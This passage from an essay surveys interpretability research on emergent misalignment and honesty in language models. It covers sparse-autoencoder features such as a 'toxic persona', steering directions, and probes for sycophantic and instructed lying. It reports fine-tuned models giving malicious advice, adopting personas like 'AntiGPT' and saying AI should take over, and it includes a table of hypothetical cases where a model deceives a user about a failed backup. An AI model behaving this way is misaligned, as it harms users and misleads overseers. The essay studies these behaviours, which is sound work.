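Subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than the effect of adding it, because the researchers had chosen the feature from 1,000 candidates for that effect. It also comes close to the test that the honesty studies lacked, since the fine-tuned models were already misbehaving without any steering. But subtracting a fixed amount at every token can push activations well past the point where the feature is absent, so the result doesn't show what would happen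 if only the feature's own contribution were removed.

The increase in the feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the fine-tuning fields. The activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using the fine-tuning texts instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. They could therefore have found it in the comparison without questions chosen to bring out misbehavior, though their steering test still depended on such questions.

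### A character with many traits

Wang and colleagues interpret the feature as "a simulated character with consistent traits". On their account, GPT-4o learned to simulate many kinds of character during its original training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the malicious characters because simulating them makes wrong answers more likely. These characters also do many other bad things, so the model became broadly misaligned.

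This would explain why training a model on bad car advice leads it to suggest bank robbery, which no single trait such as carelessness explains well. Some independent support comes from the reasoning that o3-mini writes out before it answers. After training that rewarded wrong advice, personas other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona and "AntiGPT", appeared in this reasoning on substantially more prompts than after training that rewarded correct advice.

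Six of the nine other features relate to sarcasm, some only loosely, such as one for scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched the effect of any single feature. "Misaligned" therefore seems to cover several structures in GPT-4o, which differ between a model that gives dangerous advice as a joke and one that gives it in the role of a villain.

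If the character account is right, trait words apply to the model less directly than the vindication argument assumes. "Malicious" describes the character, and the model's answers are malicious while that character shapes them. The account would be easier to test if researchers listed the character's traits before running the steering experiments. A villain could give criminal advice and still get the facts right, but could also get them wrong, so neither result would have counted against the name.

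### Tracing persona features to web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come only from learning about the field. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time.

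They then read automatically generated explanations of the features that had changed most, and picked 126 that sounded relevant. Only 25 of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, was active on attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. The steered model generated cruel plans, sometimes labelled as hypothetical, and descriptions of itself as a harmful assistant.

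As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with features drawn at random from those that had changed most. Each feature's best rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the features chosen by their explanations. So the names were informative about what the features do, but a suitable name was a poor predictor of what any particular feature would do.

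The features that caused the most misalignment when added weren't always the ones that fine-tuned models relied on. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest such feature failed to remove misalignment across all three fields. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, labeled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", brought the misalignment rate close to 1 percent. Researchers who had only added features would have picked the wrong one as the explanation.

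To see what activates the features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activity. The top documents for the "evil assistant" feature in Gemma 3 were mostly about villains. Other features were most active on accounts of domination and coercive control. The top documents for features related to sarcasm covered widely varying topics and shared only a mocking tone, so these features more likely represent a way of writing than a character.

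These documents help check the names because they come from a much broader sample than a handful of examples. But they don't show where the features came from. The models' training data is secret, so the researchers used a public collection that probably resembles it, and a document can activate a feature without having helped create it.

Fine-tuning on the documents themselves mostly made the models incoherent. Even after a language model had cleaned up the documents and paired them with matching questions, misalignment never exceeded 4.6 percent, and at that setting 32 percent of answers were incoherent. But when a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, Gemma 3's misalignment rate reached 10.4 percent with less than 10 percent incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0 percent at the same training setting, so both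 the villainous content and its form mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant's role to a character the model had already learned. That would explain why training on documents about villains isn't enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

### Whether another SAE would find the same features

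The toxic persona feature comes from one SAE, and a second SAE trained on the same activations might not contain it. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired up their features as well as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

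Some features with no counterpart in the other SAE still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

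Later studies found more stability in some settings and much less in others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each value of k on the small model Pythia-70m. The table shows the share of features that recurred, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and matching rules.

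| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Required matches | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | One other SAE | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | One other SAE | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Two other SAEs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Two other SAEs | 3% |

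Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share fewer features across random seeds, which is a concern for OpenAI's SAE because it has 2.1 million features. They also found that longer training increases the overlap, and OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as Paulo and Belrose used for their main comparison.

Unstable features, those that fail to recur, are numerous but may matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 then predicted text. Deleting stable features worsened predictions far more, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, capitalization and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. The toxic persona feature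 resembles stable features in what it responds to, but that is only indirect evidence about a much larger model.

Unstable features differed individually across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which some features shared a plane. SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. Different pairs of axes can describe every point in a plane, and no pair is the correct one. If a trait occupied such a region, the region could be real even though no single feature in it should be named after the trait.

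Researchers may not need to train many SAEs to spot unreliable features. Lim and colleagues predicted which features would recur from six measurements on a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors, and features with closer neighbors recurred more often. The method also worked on larger Pythia models and, with an adjustment, on GPT-2, but all these models are far smaller than GPT-4o.

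### Convincing names for random features

A feature can have a convincing explanation even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, then used that explanation to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models.

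This is possible because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can respond to one word without any training, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that random and trained models also differed in how stable their features were across seeds. Few features of a random GPT-2 recurred, although their explanations could still score highly.

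The simple form of this objection doesn't apply to the toxic persona feature. The feature stays active over long passages, and the words that activate it often have no obvious connection to toxicity. The evidence for it also includes changes in behavior, which an explanation score doesn't measure.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The randomized SAEs' best scores nearly matched those of normal SAEs on the standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

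The restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the directions couldn't move at all, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, although concept detection held up well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

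Chance matches are less likely to explain the toxic persona feature. Among 2.1 million random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given target would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. OpenAI hasn't published how many dimensions GPT-4o has, but the similarity would be similarly low for any large model. A random direction could still have strong effects for other reasons, so the best control would be to repeat the whole procedure with a randomized SAE. The random features that Vetter and colleagues tested don't settle this, because they came from normally trained SAEs.

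A more worrying result for trait features comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, SAEs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. TopK, the design OpenAI used, recovered 43 percent. All four recovered mainly the most common features, so an SAE could rebuild activations well and still lack a feature for a rare trait. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

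### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that we should expect much of this instability if models do have basic features. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large stock. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more of these features as they grow, starting with the most common.

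In their example, a model has separate atoms for pet, dog and cat. An SAE with room for one feature learns a blend of all three. With room for two, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, so the general pet feature seems to disappear. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately, and the pet feature returns. SAEs of different sizes can therefore contain different features even though the model has a single underlying set.

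The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70 percent of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal component analysis mostly gave no matches and never more than 15 percent.

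This is good evidence that SAEs don't divide up activations arbitrarily, but weaker evidence about any particular trait feature. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, only 2 percent of the number in the largest SAE, and according to the theory these should be the most common ones. A feature for a villainous character may well be rarer. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where researchers usually look for traits, and their proof doesn't cover atoms that always occur together.

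On the atomic theory, the toxic persona feature might be a blend, perhaps of cruelty, crime and quoted speech. A larger SAE could then split it into parts that need different names, and steering with each part separately would show whether the whole character or one of its traits causes the misalignment.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Many standard scores, including how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions, came close to the full SAE's with much less data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend that studies making claims about individual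 features check directly whether those features recur.

For the toxic persona feature, that would mean training several SAEs on GPT-4o with different seeds and repeating the comparison with each. If every SAE had a feature that responded to the same villains, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment, the feature would be much less likely to be an accident of one training run. If the SAEs instead had different features that covered the same region, the region would be a better candidate for the persona than any one feature in it.

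## Agreement between independent methods

A feature that recurs in several SAEs is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But SAEs all learn in much the same way, so a flaw in the method could affect all of them. Agreement between methods that work differently would be better evidence. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin used such agreement to argue that atoms are real. Measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave similar values even though they were based on very different phenomena. That would be a strange coincidence if molecules didn't exist.

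*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study of the first image of a black hole, explains when this kind of argument works. Every measurement depends on background assumptions, and a false assumption can produce a false result. If several methods rest on different assumptions and still agree, no single false assumption can explain the agreement. If two methods each have a 20 percent chance of reporting a structure that isn't there, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If they always err together, the chance is still 20 percent, so the second method adds no evidence.

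### How methods come to share errors

Two calculations on the same texts are not independent in this sense. Herbster and colleagues got similar honesty directions from the classifier and the difference of averages, but both methods used replies to the same 50 scenarios. If the honest replies in a sample are longer, as in the example that gave the arrow (2, 3), most calculations on that sample will mix length into the direction.

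Suppose a second experimenter uses other texts, in which the honest replies are slightly shorter than the dishonest ones, and gets (2, −1). The cosine similarity of the two arrows is 1 / (√13 × √5), or about 0.12. This disagreement is more useful than the earlier agreement because it shows that at least one arrow contains something besides honesty.

Evaluating vectors with the same judge causes a similar problem, because a judge that scores longer replies higher will favor any vector that lengthens replies, however the experimenters found it. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* discusses an extreme case called spurious convergence, in which a test would probably have given the expected result whether or not it was true. A judge that rates every polite reply as honest can't confirm an honesty direction, just as an imaging procedure that produces the same picture from very different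 data can't confirm another procedure's picture.

Applying the same method to ten models doesn't remove the method's faults either. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) points out that a study repeated in several places can be wrong in the same way each time. Results can even agree because errors happen to cancel, as *Validating the Universe in a Box* (2020) describes in cosmological simulations.

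### A table for separating traits from methods

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method, and scores reflect both. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

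Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in such a table:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. This is convergent validity.
- They should correlate more than measures of different traits by different methods do.
- They should also correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method do.
- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

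The last three concern discriminant validity, a measure's ability to distinguish its trait from others. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often lacked it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on a word-association test, but at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of courtesy. The reliability of the honesty ratings, which is their agreement with a repeat by nearly the same method, was 0.80, so the classmates barely distinguished honesty from courtesy. They may have given children they liked high ratings on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. A judge model could do the same with a pleasant reply.

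For trait directions, an experimenter could find one direction for honesty and another for warmth by contrasting instructions. A second pair could come from uninstructed replies that people had checked and sorted by what the model did. Projecting a common set of new replies onto all four directions gives four scores per reply. Here are invented correlations between those scores:

| | Honesty, from instructions | Warmth, from instructions | Honesty, from behavior |
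| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth, from instructions | 0.7 | | |
| Honesty, from behavior | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Warmth, from behavior | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Honesty scores from the two methods correlate at 0.6, but honesty and warmth scores from the same method correlate at 0.7, so scores agree more when they share a method than when they share a trait.

We can divide up the variation if we assume that each score is a sum of independent parts: one common to all four scores, one for the trait, one for the method and one specific to that score. Scores that differ in both trait and method share only the common part, so it accounts for 0.4 of the variation. The trait accounts for 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the method for 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the part specific to each score. Two thirds of the agreement between the honesty scores therefore comes from the common part, which isn't specific to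 honesty. The common part might be a real link between honesty and warmth, or it might be the effect of reply length on all four scores, and we can't tell which from the table.

Something like this method effect occurs in real steering vectors. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to generate steering vectors from prompts and finds that vectors for different concepts resemble each other partly because the prompts share templates.

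Researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's table to models' questionnaire answers. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two Big Five questionnaires and required the correlation for the same trait to exceed the correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. This tests whether the traits are distinct, but two questionnaires are not very different methods. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and agreement between two questionnaires is closer to reliability than to validity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares less similar methods, models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behavior. It relies mainly on human raters because judge models may share biases.

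### The same vector, the same predictions or the same effects

Two methods can "find the same direction" in three senses. Their vectors may be similar, with a cosine near 1. The vectors may give the same predictions, so that projecting replies onto either one ranks the replies in the same order. Or adding or removing either vector may have the same effects on the model's behavior.

The arrows (2, 3) and (2, −1), whose entries stand for honesty and length, are nearly perpendicular but can still agree in their predictions and effects. They rank the honesty of equally long replies identically, though they disagree about a long lie. Adding either one has the same effect if the model's behavior depends only on the honesty entry. Because agreement in predictions depends on how the replies vary, some researchers weight similarity by the covariance of real activations.

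Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared the effects of steering vectors built in four ways. They planted hints pointing to a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions, then steered models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. One method compared reasoning that did and didn't mention the hint, another compared ready-made templates, and the other two adjusted a vector until certain sentences became likely. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, each method raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

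In that model, the vectors from real reasoning and from templates had similar effects and a cosine similarity of 0.80. But a vector from another set of questions also worked, although it didn't align with the others, so vectors didn't have to be similar to have similar effects. Vector similarity didn't guarantee an effect either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions were moderately similar, yet steering had little effect on two of the three sets.

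The four methods agree in their effects, but they are not fully independent, because they all used the same questions with hints, the same layer and the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that steering made the model more likely to choose the hinted answer. On MMLU, the model chose that answer 32 percent of the time without steering and 35 percent with it. Among those answers, the share whose reasoning left out the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent with steering. The vector therefore seems to have affected how often the model mentioned the hint far more than how often it used it.

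Directions that steer a model similarly can also make very different predictions when used to detect concepts. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested directions on 11 tasks, such as translation and avoiding repetition. Directions learned by fine-tuning steered well but detected the corresponding concepts only slightly better than random directions did. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer if the strength of the push was learned separately for each context, though random directions usually worked less well. Agreement in effects is therefore weak evidence of a common structure when the experimenter has trained the intervention to produce those effects.

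Similar vectors also do not reliably have similar effects. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) studies models that produce both text and images. In the middle layers of one model, the happiness-versus-sadness vectors found in text and in images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Across models, layers and concepts, more similar vectors tended to transfer better between text and images, but the rank correlation was only 0.38.

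### A direction that transfers between misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is a good case for testing convergence because many kinds of harmful training data produce it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether different data also produce the same internal change. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, training only small added matrices called adapters. At each layer, they computed the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations on its misaligned and aligned answers.

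Adding the direction to the original model made up to 50 percent of its answers misaligned. To remove the direction from a misaligned model, they replaced each activation h with

h' = h − (v·h)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. This leaves nothing along v. According to Turner and Soligo's post on the Alignment Forum, they took a direction from a model with nine small adapters trained on medical advice, and removed it from a model with 336 larger adapters trained on extreme sports. Misalignment in the sports model fell from 20.2 to 4.5 percent.

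Removing the direction, like subtracting the toxic persona feature, worked on a model that was already misaligned. But here the direction came from a different model, and removing it can't push activations far past zero. An artifact of one medical dataset would not explain this result well.

The vectors themselves also agree. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers between directions from models trained on different data. But Nadaf points out that all these models started from the same one. The calculation was also the same each time, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

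Soligo and colleagues also obtained a direction by a very different method. They trained a minimal adapter at a single layer, which adds

(a·x)b

to the residual stream, where x is the adapter's input and training determines the vectors a and b. In effect, b is a steering vector and a·x sets its strength for each token. Nobody computed b by contrasting good and bad answers, yet it made the model misaligned. Its cosine similarity with the difference of averages at the same layer was only 0.04.

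The two vectors are weakly related. Their cosine similarity of 0.04 is nearly three times the typical magnitude for random vectors with 5,120 entries, which is about 1/√5120, or 0.014. Even a small overlap can evidently have a large effect, since removing the component along v from b reduced misalignment by 30 percent, although that component made up only 4 percent of b's length. The vectors also had partly similar effects. When the researchers steered with each one separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42.

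Removing v from the whole residual stream at the adapter's layer cut misalignment by 76 percent, much more than removing it from b alone. Since this model had no other adapter, most of the activity along v at that layer must have come from parts that fine-tuning hadn't changed. So misaligned answers may depend on v, even if v isn't the main thing that fine-tuning added.

### Why training might converge

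*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning on bad medical advice can teach a model to give such advice without making it generally misaligned. This happened when the researchers trained the model with an added KL divergence term, which penalizes changes in its predicted probabilities. Without this penalty, the model became generally misaligned.

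They compared the two solutions and found that the general one was more efficient and more stable. It had a lower loss on the training data, and disturbing it did less damage. It also had more influence on the model's predictions on text like that used in its original training. These differences help explain why separate training runs converge. If one general change is easier to learn than many narrow ones, different datasets can lead to it even if none of them describes it.

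This makes the convergence easier to explain but weakens the comparison with Perrin. His methods agreed because they all counted the same molecules, whereas the fine-tuned models may have converged because they all began as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in which one change was easy to make. That would still be a discovery about Qwen's internal structure, but it wouldn't show that other models have the same structure or that "misalignment" describes it.

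Other measurements support some shared structure. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* compares how fine-tuning changed the weights, which doesn't require contrasting good and bad answers. The changes were relatively similar across harmful datasets, and models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models were still broadly misaligned.

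Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked instead at attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention component of each layer. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the same three kinds of advice. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the lists were random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand.

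Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. Misalignment fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for the sports one. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 percent. These figures come from only nine prompts.

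The medical model wrote all the answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the directions, so the three searches shared a possible source of error. If the shared answers explained the results, one might expect the heads to matter most in the medical model, but they mattered least there. The shared answers are therefore probably not the whole explanation, though the common starting model could be.

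### When the training data look different

The three kinds of harmful advice also share a format, in which someone asks for advice and gets a bad answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed this format but kept the content in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In one case, a question about blood donation became a request for a computer function that contained the same bad advice. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset can also cause emergent misalignment. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the misalignment direction from medical advice and three others in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

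| Compared with medical advice in chat format | Content | Format | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice as code | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes in chat format | Different | Same | 0.80 |
| Unpopular tastes as code | Different | Different | −0.12 |

If we treat content as the trait and format as the method, method outweighs trait here, as in the invented example. Soligo and colleagues could reply that the trait is misalignment, which all four models share to some degree, so a cosine of 0.80 across such different content is evidence for that trait. Campbell and Fiske noted that what counts as trait or method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. On either reading, though, changing the format greatly reduced the agreement.

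A second experiment makes it less likely that the code-format models learned a weaker version of the same thing, a possible explanation because putting data in code format roughly halved misalignment on average. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, which made 4.48 percent of its answers misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 percent. Removing the direction found in a copy fine-tuned on insecure code more than tripled it, to 15.28 percent. If that direction were a weak copy of the medical one, removing it should have lowered misalignment a little.

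The scores are fairly noisy. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge's ratings of how evil each answer was had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. Li and colleagues took this as support for the judge, partly because it agreed about equally well with two other judge models, though these may share its mistakes.

### Whether the shared structure deserves the name

I think this agreement is much better evidence that some models share a structure than that the structure should be called misalignment. Removing one model's direction from a second model tests whether the two have something in common. The test would also succeed if the common factor were recklessness, contempt for the user or, as in the toxic persona account, a habit of playing villains.

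To favor one trait name for a direction over another, researchers need the comparisons between traits that Campbell and Fiske asked for. Soligo and Turner computed separate directions for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance. Steering with the gender direction made all of the misaligned answers sexist, so its effect was specific. But these directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. Soligo and Turner suggest that each direction may combine general misalignment with a topic, and they are cautious about claiming to have found a vector for sexism.

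Nadaf's experiments make "recklessness" a serious rival. He ran the same answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one of the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, their length and content can't explain the difference in activations. For each of four fields, he kept the four directions that best captured this difference. Together they span a subspace, which is like a plane but with more dimensions.

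On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the recklessness subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Nadaf repeated the procedure for style and topic. The recklessness directions common to all fields overlapped by only 0.18 with those for style and 0.10 with those for topic. This is good evidence that recklessness is distinct from both, although style was even more consistent across fields, at 0.80.

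When Nadaf removed the recklessness subspace throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the training data. He didn't test whether this model could still portray a reckless character in fiction, so the removal may have left it unable to represent such characters at all.

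"Reckless" fits the training data well, since risky investments and extreme sports both involve risk. It fits some of the resulting behavior less well, such as sexist answers or saying that AI should take over. A broader word like "evil" would cover these, but Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models don't behave much like models told to be evil. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil. For models prompted to be evil, the average was −0.08. But in Olmo the two correlations were nearly the same, at −0.65 and −0.66.

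Judges also apply the label "misaligned" to answers from models that don't show the broad pattern. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on unobjectionable advice about choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding livestock. The models then also chose between people by sex, and between 29 and 51 percent of their answers to questions about gender equality were judged misaligned. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the rate was at most 1.8 percent. A model could evidently give sexist answers that the judge labeled misaligned without becoming generally malicious.

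## How many directions answer to the word honesty

"Honest", like "misaligned", may refer to several structures inside a model. Researchers who study honesty label statements by at least four properties: whether the statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, whether the model is saying what it takes to be true, and whether the model intends to deceive. A common working rule is that a model takes something to be true if it says so consistently when it has no reason to lie. The four properties are usually correlated, so a direction found from ordinary replies could represent any of them, but any two can diverge. In the table, a user asks a model whether last night's backup ran.

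| Properties that come apart | Case |
| --- | --- |
| The statement's truth, and the model's taking it to be true | The backup failed, but a faulty log leads the model to take it to have run. |
| The statement's truth, and saying what one takes to be true | Misled by the log, the model reports in good faith that the backup ran. |
| The statement's truth, and intending to deceive | The model knows the backup never started. It says, correctly, that the log shows no errors, so that the user will stop asking. |
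| Taking something to be true, and saying it | The model knows the backup failed but agrees with a user who is sure it ran. |
| Taking a statement to be false, and intending to deceive | The model knows the backup failed but writes "the backup ran" as a line in a play the user requested. |
| Saying what one takes to be true, and intending to deceive | The model says that the backup failed, in a tone meant to make the user think it is joking. |

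### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far one direction covers such cases, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. Most of these statements are simple enough that what the model represents as true probably differs little from what is true.

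They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to learn its own answers. Then they asked again, adding an expert's biography, such as that of a Stanford physics professor, and the expert's answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the expert's, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with a reply to the same question in which the expert's answer matched the model's own. The model switched to the expert's answer on 8.5 percent of questions.

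Some of these switches may not be lies. A person unsure of an answer can sincerely defer to a physics professor, and the model switched more often when it was less confident or had been wrong. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had been confident, or only those where it had been right, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

For what they call expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and supplied both true and false statements as its replies. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

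Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the probes trained on truth scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, where 0.5 is chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well on every type. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

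What this direction represents depends heavily on the expectation-inverted labels. A true statement from someone who is supposed to be dishonest breaks the user's instruction, but the speaker isn't asserting anything they disbelieve. When von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, they labeled similar cases the opposite way, counting a correct answer as truthful even if the instructions demanded a wrong one. Their probe also worked across all their tests in the same Llama model.

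A simplified example, in which each activation has two entries, shows how both probes could succeed. The first entry is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The second is 1 if the statement fits what the prompt asked for and 0 if it doesn't. After a request for a fact, a true statement gives (1, 1) and a false one (0, 0). After an instruction to be dishonest, a true statement gives (1, 0) and a false one (0, 1). A probe trained only on requests for facts might learn the direction (1, 1), which scores both statements at 1 after the dishonest instruction and so performs at chance there. The direction (1, 0) fits von Klinski and colleagues' labels, and (0, 1) fits those of Ying and colleagues. Each classifies every statement correctly under both prompts by its own labels, but only (1, 0) tracks truth.

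The general direction that Ying and colleagues found can't only track whether a reply fits the prompt, because it also detects sycophantic lies in a set where both the lie and the honest reply agree with the user. But working in every domain doesn't settle what a direction should be called, since the experimenters decided what counted as a lie in each one.

### Why weighted similarity predicts transfer

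Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others don't. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, even for pairs that transferred well. They replaced it with a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

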